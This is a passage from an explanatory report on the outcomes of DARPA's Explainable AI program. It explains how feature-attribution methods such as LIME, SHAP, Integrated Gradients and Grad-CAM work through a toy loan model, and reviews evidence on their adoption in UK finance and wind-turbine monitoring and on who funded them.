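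A 2015 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined ten DARPA programs and identified four factors that helped technologies reach users: demand from the military or industry, a link to an area in which DARPA has a lasting interest, active collaboration with possible recipients, and clear technical goals that the program met (GAO-16-5). XAITK does reasonably well on the first three, since the department wanted testing tools, DARPA kept investing in AI, and Kitware was talking to its future customer early. The XAI program does worst on the fourth, because DARPA dropped the common test problems and never got its predictive model of explanation.

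XAITK did transition in DARPA's sense of the word, because CDAO adopted it and paid to maintain it. It's hard to say whether one toolkit is a good return on a program of this size, because the auditors found DARPA's records of past outcomes too inconsistent to calculate a reliable success rate for comparison.

### Guarantees instead of explanations

The XAI program may also have influenced Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described in its budget as an "outgrowth" of XAI, although it sought guarantees instead of explanations. For example, an operator with good reason to believe that a drone will never leave a permitted area might fly it without understanding any of its turns.

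Assured Autonomy can't have grown out of XAI's final results, because it was already funded in fiscal 2018, when the XAI teams were still in their first phase. The word "outgrowth" also comes from a budget request, where an agency has some reason to present each program as building on the last. If an assured system entered service without explanations, that would be evidence against the claim that opacity keeps useful systems out of use.

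DARPA also wanted explanations from at least one other program, Adversarial AI for RF, which was meant to protect AI from deception in areas such as electronic warfare. It asked for $9.0 million for fiscal 2019 to start the program, and wanted the resulting devices to give human-understandable explanations for the actions they suggested, "to the maximum extent possible". This requirement was set at the start of the program, so it is weak evidence of what any radio or jammer eventually did.

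### From Network Dissection to mechanistic interpretability

The XAI program's most interesting influence may be on research rather than on any product. In April 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed a way to find out what the individual units of an image network respond to. The method takes one unit, runs many images through the network, and marks the places where that unit is most active. It then compares those places with labels showing where the windows, trees or wheels are. A natural score for the match is

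$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

where $A$ is the area in which the unit is active and $C$ is the area that the labels assign to the concept. If a unit is active over 3,000 pixels, windows cover 5,000, and the two overlap in 2,000, the score is 2,000 / 6,000, or about 33 percent. Researchers can then call it a window unit and check the label against new images.

The paper came out just before the nominal start of DARPA's XAI program, which funded the next steps but didn't originate the idea. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version that followed in November, credits an XAI contract as well as National Science Foundation grants. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a survey, presents network dissection as one of the program's efforts.

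A match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation, so a unit might be active wherever there are trees and still do nothing to produce them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested for a causal role in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, again with money from the XAI contract. They took a network that generates pictures of churches and switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the network filled in the wall and windows behind it.

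Switching on 20 door units at chosen places made doors appear on buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So a unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which a list of labeled units leaves out. Single units were also incomplete as explanations. One window unit predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often drew large windows without using it.

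This practice of finding a component, changing it and watching the output is central to mechanistic interpretability. Bau also co-wrote one of the field's best-known papers about language models, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which examines where a model stores a fact such as the location of a landmark. Using a method called causal tracing, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the landmark's name so that the model no longer gave the right city, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. The decisive states were mostly in the middle layers, at the last word of the name. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights there and make the model give a different answer.

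Changing a model's answer doesn't prove that researchers have found where the fact is stored. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) includes an edit that makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada. If the edit had changed the stored fact, it should also work when the statement is reversed or uses synonyms. ROME, an editing method, did much worse on both tests, and the paper concludes that it changes only an association between particular words. The church experiment has a milder version of this problem, since switching off the best 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree area in place.

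Researchers still use these tools. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) applies ROME and its successor to a small Google model and combines the edits with attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another. It edits only one fact per model because the component that makes the model readable deteriorates as edits accumulate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers, in a single framework, the image units that dissection studied and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that separate a layer's activity into more readable parts. Researchers asked what the older units responded to and how to tell, and those questions are still open for the newer features.

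DARPA deserves part of the credit for this work. The XAI contract clearly supported the step from matching units to changing them. The link from there to language models is weaker, because it consists of a shared researcher and a similar method rather than a grant. The 2020 paper also had support from a joint MIT-IBM research lab, the National Science Foundation, Spain's science ministry and a Hong Kong scheme for young researchers, and it cites earlier work by others on inspecting and controlling single neurons. Mechanistic interpretability would almost certainly exist without the XAI program, though one line of research within it might have developed more slowly.

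The results are tools for researchers, though Bau, Zhu and colleagues also built a public online painting program in which a user adds a dome or a tree by switching on the corresponding units in a network. The program gave people useful control over the network, but nobody relied on it to make decisions.

### Programs outside the United States

Other governments funded explanation research in the same years, and their results are similarly hard to attribute to a single grant. South Korea's science ministry funded a project called "A machine learning and statistical inference framework for explainable artificial intelligence", whose grant number dates from 2017. One product was *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019), a feature-attribution method that compares the contributions of a network's individual units. The paper also lists a second Korean grant, for brain-inspired AI, and one from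 the European Research Council, so the method cannot be counted as a return on the explainability grant alone.

A published method does not reach even the first level of adoption until somebody releases software that runs it. The French-Canadian DEEL project released Xplique, a library of explanation methods. Xplique is comparable to XAITK before CDAO's involvement, when developers could get the software but no outside organisation had committed to maintaining it.

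South Korea's XAI research centre produced a spin-off company, INEEJI. A company has a stronger reason than a laboratory to put its work in front of customers, so publicly funded explanations could plausibly reach a working system this way. But customers may buy a product because its predictions save them money and never look at the explanations. To tell whether the explanations are used, one would need to know whether customers see them and whether operators act differently when they have them.

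## How do the most used explanation methods work?

LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are post-hoc methods that give features attribution scores. The scores depend on choices that a loan officer looking at a bar chart will probably never see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no such method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the scores.

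A very small loan model is enough to show how much the choices matter. It gives an applicant 10 points for a good income, and 6 more if she has a good income and no debt. If $u$ is 1 for a good income and $d$ is 1 for no debt (and each is 0 otherwise), her score is

$$f(u,d) = 10u + 6ud$$

The applicant has both, so she scores 16. Her income alone accounts for 10 of those points. The other 6 depend on both facts together, so giving each fact a separate score means dividing those 6 points somehow.

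### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The software makes many copies of the input with random parts removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

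$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if a copy still has part $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The software chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original. Closer copies count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the explanation readable, the software first picks a small number of parts (10 patches in one of the paper's image examples). It then fits weights only for those parts, and these weights are the explanation.

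Only four copies are possible in the loan model, so LIME can use them all. The copy with both facts scores 16, the one with income alone scores 10, and the other two score 0. If each removed fact halves a copy's influence, the best fit gives income a weight of 14 and no debt a weight of 4. If all four copies count equally, the weights are 13 and 3. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 16 and 6, the amounts the score would fall if the software removed one fact and kept the other. The weights therefore depend on $\sigma$, and nothing in the model determines which $\sigma$ is right.

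The weighted sum can also differ from the score it is supposed to explain. In the first of these fits, it gives the applicant 15.3 points, not 16. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, though the software can measure how well the sum fits and show the user. The choice of parts also limits the explanation. For example, removing patches from a photograph won't reveal that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tone. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds some noise.

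LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure was misleading and could remove the message headers.

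### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something together might divide the proceeds. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed letting the players join one at a time, crediting each with the amount by which the total rises when they join, and averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the total. Feature $i$ receives

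$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a group of features already added, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Most models can't run with features missing, so the missing values have to be filled in. The simplest way is to use the values of a reference applicant, called a baseline. The table shows the loan example worked out with two different baselines.

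| Baseline | Order of joining | Income adds | No debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor income, has debt (score 0) | Income first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| | No debt first | 16 − 0 = 16 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| | **Average** | **13** | **3** |
| Good income, has debt (score 10) | Income first | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| | No debt first | 16 − 16 = 0 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| | **Average** | **0** | **6** |

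With the first baseline, income gets its own 10 points plus half of the shared 6. With the second, income gets nothing, because the reference applicant also has a good income. The leading reason changes from income to having no debt, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both lists are correct, because they compare her score of 16 with different reference scores, 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

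*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) presents this freedom to choose the baseline as useful. A refused applicant could get an explanation whose baseline matches her on everything she can't change. Her age would then score zero, but her lack of a high school diploma might not. However, a bank whose model decides by postcode could hide this by choosing a baseline with the applicant's postcode, which makes the postcode's score exactly zero.

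Shapley's rule guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. It also guarantees consistency, meaning that if a developer changes the model so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score won't fall. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values have these two properties and a third, that missing features get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, a rule that always adds the features in the same order. For a model that multiplies three features together, it gives all the credit to the last one and still meets the three conditions. Restoring Shapley's original condition that interchangeable features get equal scores rules it out. But even a correct uniqueness proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

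The exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every group of features, which means more than a million groups for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the work by fitting LIME's weighted sum to a sample of groups, with the influence of each copy $z$ set to

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features the copy keeps. This is infinite when a copy keeps all the features or none, so the fitted sum has to match both the applicant and the baseline exactly. In the loan example with the first baseline, the two weights must add up to 16 while coming as close as possible to 10 for income alone and 0 for no debt alone. The answer is 13 and 3 again.

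### Two ways to fill in missing features

People often want to compare an applicant with the average over many others instead of a single baseline. There are two common ways to do this, and they give different answers whenever features are related. Marginal filling-in takes the missing values from randomly chosen people in the data, whatever is already known about the applicant. Conditional filling-in takes them only from people who share the applicant's known values:

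$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $x_S$ are the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the missing features.

Suppose half of the bank's past applicants had a good income and no debt, and the other half had neither. The average score is 8 and hers is 16, so there are 8 points to divide. Marginal filling-in gives income 6.5 and no debt 1.5, because half of the draws are applicants with neither, which produce the 13 and 3 from the table, and the other half are applicants like her, which add nothing. Conditional filling-in gives 4 each, because in these data either fact implies the other, so whichever one joins first raises the expected score from 8 to 16 and gets all 8 points.

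Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average, but suggested approximating it by the marginal one because that is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the right definition. In their example, a model uses only the first of two identical columns, but the conditional average gives half the credit to the second. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden feature such as race.

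Defenders of conditional filling-in object that marginal filling-in can run the model on combinations that don't occur in the data, such as a person with a poor income and no debt in the loan example. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional filling-in, warns that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance and can lead to misleading conclusions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites arguments that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability.

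Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make the most convincing case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that the choice depends on the question. For a refused loan, the question is what this particular model did. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. Using the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because for a model of this type the marginal scores almost directly measure how much the output changes when a feature is replaced with its average. But that is the kind of thing a refused applicant wants to know.

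Their second experiment used a model to answer a question about biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional scores found more of the 40. When several genes rise and fall together, a model may pick one almost arbitrarily, so a researcher choosing which genes to test in the laboratory benefits from scores that spread the credit among them. Although conditional scores misled the auditor, Chen and colleagues add that these scores can sometimes reveal discrimination, because a model may depend on a sensitive feature through correlated features that act as proxies for it.

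Conditional scores are harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so software has to estimate it. The simplest estimate uses only people who match the applicant exactly, but it fails easily. If incomes, ages and savings are so precise that no two people share a value, any single feature matches only the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same score.

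Under either choice, the scores describe the inputs to a calculation. Janzing and colleagues stress that treating these inputs as causes of the output requires no claim about causes in the world. A high score for "no debt" doesn't show that paying off a debt makes a borrower more likely to repay the next one. Nor does it guarantee that paying off the debt would raise the model's output for her, since the money might come out of savings that the model also counts.

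### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for these models. A feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so the software can treat each tree separately. At each split, the calculation follows the applicant's branch if the feature is known. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

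Doing this separately for each group of features would still take too long. TreeSHAP sends all the groups down the tree together and, at each branch, records only the proportion of groups of each size that reach it. This is enough because the weight in Shapley's formula depends only on a group's size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, this reduces the running time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, a factor of about $10^{30}$ becomes a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

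This way of handling missing features falls between the marginal and conditional approaches. Suppose the loan model is a tree that splits first on income and then, for good incomes only, on debt. Half of the training cases had a poor income, and all of those people had debts. If we know only that the applicant has no debt, the true conditional average is 16, since everyone without debt had a good income. TreeSHAP gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 16 = 8, because the tree never split the poor-income cases by debt and so doesn't record how many of them had debts. Lundberg confirmed to Sundararajan and Najmi that the method assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". According to Janzing and colleagues, the SHAP software's tree explainer had switched to marginal filling-in by November 2019. Two analysts with different versions could therefore get different scores from the same model.

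Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people on Mechanical Turk to divide credit in a simple disease model, where a patient with both fever and cough has a risk of 80 instead of the average 20. The most common answer was an equal split between the two symptoms, which SHAP also gives. This is evidence that SHAP's scores are plausible, but their faithfulness to the model depends on the mathematics and on the method used to fill in missing values.

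### Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, developers can cheaply compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. But a gradient can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

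$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the loan example, the path raises $u$ and $d$ together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the gradient is $10 + 6\alpha$ for income and $6\alpha$ for no debt. Their averages over the path are 13 and 3, the same as the Shapley values for that baseline.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Suppose an applicant's income would support a loan of $100,000, her house would support $300,000, and the bank lends the smaller amount. Starting with both amounts at zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire $100,000 to income, because income limits the loan at every point on the path to the actual amounts. Shapley values attribute $50,000 to each, because the loan stays at zero until both amounts are in place. Sundararajan and colleagues consider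 it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can check the result, because the scores should add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

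The baseline matters as much here as for SHAP. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture because it shows no object. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that is already black scores zero even if the network relied on it, and a map of a black sheep in the snow could leave out the sheep. The method also assumes that the network's behaviour on the intermediate steps, which are dimmed versions of the photograph, helps explain its behaviour on the original. The method needs useful gradients, so it doesn't suit decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

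Integrated Gradients always gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, however different they are inside. This is a sensible requirement for dividing credit among inputs, but it means that the method can't show how a network reached its answer. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". The scores still helped them find a design fault in a chemistry network. Atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores because the network didn't properly combine information about atoms and their bonds.

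### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works on convolutional networks, a common type of image model. Each layer of such a network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a feature map showing where it found its pattern. Early filters tend to respond to edges, and later ones to things like ears or wheels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most meaningful but the network still keeps track of where they are. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, they give each feature map $A^k$ a weight equal to the average gradient over its $Z$ cells, and then add up the weighted maps:

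$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose an "ear" map has weight 0.5 for the class "cat" and a "wheel" map has weight −0.2. A cell with activity 4 in the ear map and 1 in the wheel map gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with activity 0 in the ear map and 6 in the wheel map gets −1.2, which ReLU changes to 0. The wheel counted against "cat", but on the heat map it looks the same as empty background. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating the chosen object.

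Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network, whereas RISE runs the network again for every mask, often thousands of times. Grad-CAM also requires no baseline. However, it summarizes how the rest of the network uses each feature map with one average gradient, which is only an approximation when the later layers are nonlinear. Its values also don't add up to the class score, so a cell twice as bright as another didn't necessarily contribute twice as much to the score.

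The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, it had 14 by 14 cells, so for a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" came from the cat, not the dog beside it, but the researchers acknowledge that it leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To add detail, they multiply the map by a finer one from an earlier gradient method. The combined picture highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

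## Which methods are in use today, and who paid for them?

SHAP is the explanation method with the best evidence of commercial use, and the paper that introduced it acknowledges no funding from DARPA's XAI program. Most of that evidence comes from British finance, where two regulators asked firms which methods they used. The evidence mainly covers people who build and check models. Much less is known about whether loan officers, maintenance crews or customers ever see the results.

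### What UK financial firms use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports answers from 118 firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81 percent of those used some explanation method. More than half of firms used three or more methods. The most popular were feature importance, at 72 percent, and SHAP, at 64 percent. It is unclear whether the 64 percent refers to all firms using AI or only to those using an explanation method, so SHAP had between about 46 and 57 users in the sample.

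Feature importance, the most popular method in the survey, ranks the inputs by how much they matter to a model overall. For a model made of decision trees, one common version adds up how much each feature's splits reduced the error during training. A bank might learn from it that missed payments matter most across all its applicants, but not why the model refused a particular applicant, which is what a loan officer is most likely to ask. The method did not come from DARPA's program, since statisticians were ranking features this way by 2001 at the latest.

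SHAP can explain a single refusal, and it suits the models these firms had. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 32 percent of the AI uses that firms reported. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, came second with 10 percent. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, is fast on tree models, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM don't suit them. A hospital that mostly analyses scans might well choose a different method, so SHAP's lead in finance isn't good evidence that it leads everywhere.

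These answers put SHAP at the second level of adoption, use by developers, if the staff who check models for risk count as developers. They don't show that it has reached the third level, because the published figures don't distinguish charts in validation reports from charts on loan officers' screens.

The figures also count firms, which differ widely in how much AI they run. The median firm had nine uses, but the median large international bank had 49. A bank that applied SHAP to one fraud model among its 49 uses would count the same as a lender that applied it to every loan. Having a method also does not guarantee that a firm understands its model. Of firms using or planning to use AI, 34 percent claimed a "complete understanding" of the technologies they used, while 46 percent reported a partial one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

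### What has changed since 2024

The two regulators published another survey in October 2026. Generative AI made up 56 percent of the systems that firms reported, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The nearest comparable figure in 2024 was 17 percent, for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). The rise is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), discussing the survey's adoption figures, warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed.

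SHAP divides a single number, such as an applicant's credit score, among the model's inputs. A language model that drafts a letter to a customer produces hundreds of words, each with its own probability, so someone must first choose which number to explain. Explaining one word's probability may do little to show why the letter's overall advice was bad.

Many of the newer systems also come from outside suppliers. Legal 500 reports that suppliers provided 39 percent of the systems and 53 percent of those that firms considered highly material, meaning those with the most at stake. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81 percent of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 percent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 percent did for suppliers' systems. Kernel SHAP and LIME can in principle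 explain a supplier's model, because they need only its outputs. But the bank has to be able to run the model many times on altered inputs, and the supplier may charge for each run or limit the number of runs.

Some firms doubt that feature attributions have a future. The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view that understanding how inputs map to outputs wasn't tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Feature attributions are meant to provide that understanding. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The firms were talking to their regulator about the burden of its rules, so they had some reason to say that a demanding requirement no longer made sense, though they may still be right about language models.

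The share of AI systems with explanations can fall even if no firm stops using SHAP. Suppose a bank has 20 AI systems, all of them credit and fraud models explained with SHAP, and then adds 30 writing assistants without explanations. The share with explanations falls from 100 to 40 percent, though the bank still uses SHAP on the same 20 models. The 2024 figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how firms treat models that score loans and flag fraud, but a poor one for the full range of systems they now call AI.

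Some explanations do seem to reach customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says that the FCA's 2026 report on good and bad practice expresses concern about firms that give technical explanations consumers cannot understand. The FCA probably wouldn't raise this if no firm did it, so this is some evidence for the third level of adoption, though it doesn't identify the methods or the number of firms. The FCA was equally concerned about firms that focus on how a model works and never show that customers get good outcomes.

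### Who inside a company wants an explanation?

In the best-known early study of the question, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They found that most deployed explanations served machine learning engineers debugging a model, and few served the people affected by the model's decisions. Feature importance was the most popular kind of explanation then too.

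An engineer debugging a model can use an imperfect explanation because she can test it. If a chart suggests that a fraud model relies on the server's time zone, she can change the time zone in some test cases, check whether the output changes, and discard the chart if it was wrong. A refused applicant can't run such a test, and showing applicants the explanation may also embarrass the company or help people game the model. The interviewees weren't a random sample of companies, so "most" refers only to the organisations in the study, which is now old. But its finding fits the British survey, in which firms widely report having methods and there is much less evidence that customers see the output.

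The large cloud companies sold explanation tools to the same audience. By the early 2020s, customers who built models on Amazon's cloud could get attributions from a version of Kernel SHAP. Google's cloud offered Integrated Gradients and an approximation to Shapley values, and Microsoft's machine learning service used explainers based on SHAP. These products show the first level of adoption, availability as software. They are slightly better evidence of demand than a free package on a university website, because a company pays engineers to maintain each feature. However, a cloud provider may offer explanations because its competitors do, or so that its sales staff can tell a bank's compliance department that the feature exists.

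### A wind farm that wanted more than SHAP

A project at ScottishPower Renewables is a more detailed example of researchers trying to explain a model's predictions to people who would use them at work. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which predicts whether a turbine's brake pad will fail within a given period. It uses gradient boosting on about 1,400 features, such as component temperatures and vibration. A false alarm sends technicians up a turbine unnecessarily, which is expensive and can be dangerous.

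The explanations go first to a monitoring team, who understand both the turbines and machine learning. When they notice a warning from the model, they write a summary for the operations team, who decide what to do and may alert staff at the wind farm. Zytek and colleagues call people like the monitoring team "bridges", and found them easier to work with than the eventual users, who had little spare time and often couldn't say what kind of explanation would help them. The researchers learned this on an earlier project, where they planned to work directly with call screeners at a child welfare service but ended up working with them through social scientists.

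The researchers first chose SHAP scores because users had found them the most helpful explanation in past studies. The monitoring team then asked for similar cases, so that an engineer could see past readings that resembled the current ones and find out whether those brake pads had failed. The team also asked for an overall ranking that showed whether each feature raised or lowered predictions, which the standard ranking for their kind of model doesn't show. The researchers also added a way to compare the same turbine at different times. They rebuilt the screens with simpler software so that they could change them quickly, and expected to keep adding and removing explanations. They don't mention dropping any in the published account.

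The explanations did change the design, but mainly because people found that feature scores weren't enough. SHAP scores only describe how the model arrived at a warning. Past cases give the engineer evidence about whether the warning is correct, for example if four of the five most similar turbines turned out to have healthy brakes.

Readers can also easily mistake the scores for causes. A typical summary for operations might state that the model predicts a failure "because of an increase in the brake caliper temperature", and an engineer could easily conclude that heat is wearing out the brake. Several of the 1,400 features appear to summarize related sensor readings in different ways, so the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in could affect which of them ranks highest.

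When Zytek and colleagues wrote their account, they were still revising the screens and needed the monitoring team's approval before deployment. That puts the project just short of the third level. They planned to reach the fourth by running the system for one to three months and comparing the company's normal performance measures with those from similar past periods. They preferred this to a formal user study, which would take up the engineers' time and leave out much of the complexity of real decisions.

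Their plan ran into a problem that probably affects many deployments: the failures that matter are rare. Brake pads failed about once a month across all the turbines. If failures occur independently at that rate, the probability of seeing $k$ of them in three months is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-3}\,3^k}{k!}$$

If three failures are expected in a three-month period, the chance of one or none is $4e^{-3}$, or about 20 percent, even if the system does nothing. Zytek and colleagues recognised that failures were too rare to measure the benefit in a practical length of time. They thought the share of warnings that the operations team investigated further might be a more promising measure.

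That measure is practical, but a convincing chart could raise the share by leading engineers to investigate more false alarms, which would make their decisions worse. The company would also need to count how many investigations found a worn brake. If the model and the explanations are both new, a comparison with past periods can't separate their effects. To find out what the explanations add, the company would have to give some engineers the model's warnings without explanations.

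Iberdrola, the energy company that owns ScottishPower, paid for the project and supplied the data. So a company was willing to fund work on explanations for its own staff, at least up to the trial stage.

### Who paid for the methods?

The XAI program did not produce LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. The acknowledgments in the original papers show who funded the four methods.

| Method | First public version | Funding | Type |
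|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | February 2016 | US Office of Naval Research; TerraSwarm, a research centre sponsored by DARPA and the chip industry | General research grants |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | National Science Foundation, Navy and Army research offices, private foundations, Google, Amazon and others | Mostly general research grants, with some company money |
| Integrated Gradients | March 2017 | No outside grant; all three authors worked at Google | Company research |
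| SHAP | May 2017 | National Science Foundation, National Institutes of Health, American Cancer Society | General science and medical grants |

None of the four funding entries comes from a program justified by the adoption argument. The dates fit this, since three of the methods were public before the XAI program's nominal start on 1 May 2017, and SHAP appeared later that month, too soon for a new contract to have paid for it. DARPA's call had cited LIME, so in that case the method influenced the program.

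DARPA as an agency deserves a little credit for LIME. Its money reached the researchers through TerraSwarm, a centre set up to study large networks of sensors and other connected devices, not to explain AI decisions to users. SHAP built on LIME, so some of that credit extends to SHAP. This is a good argument for giving capable researchers general support, but a poor one for a dedicated explanation program.

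Grad-CAM is the closest case. In a longer journal version, published online in 2019, its researchers thank the XAI program for a grant, along with their earlier funders. DARPA therefore helped pay for further work on a method that already existed, as it did with network dissection. Someone reading only the journal version could easily conclude that the program produced Grad-CAM.

The table supports public funding of research in general, since government money contributed to three of the four methods, but it can't show which kind of funding gives better value. It includes only methods that people use, so it leaves out every general grant that led to nothing. The National Science Foundation also funds far more projects than the XAI program's twelve teams, so it had many more chances to succeed. The earliest methods also had a head start. Once SHAP had working software and a place in cloud products,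 a slightly better method from an XAI team in 2020 would have had trouble displacing it.

### Could DARPA have been a catalyst?

DARPA might have sped up research that it didn't pay for. The program's managers claimed this in their 2021 retrospective, and the idea is reasonable, though such influence wouldn't appear in a paper's acknowledgements. When a large funder announces that a problem matters, students may choose it for their theses, universities may hire people who work on it, and companies may expect customers to ask about it. Researchers who bid for the money and lose may carry on with their projects anyway.

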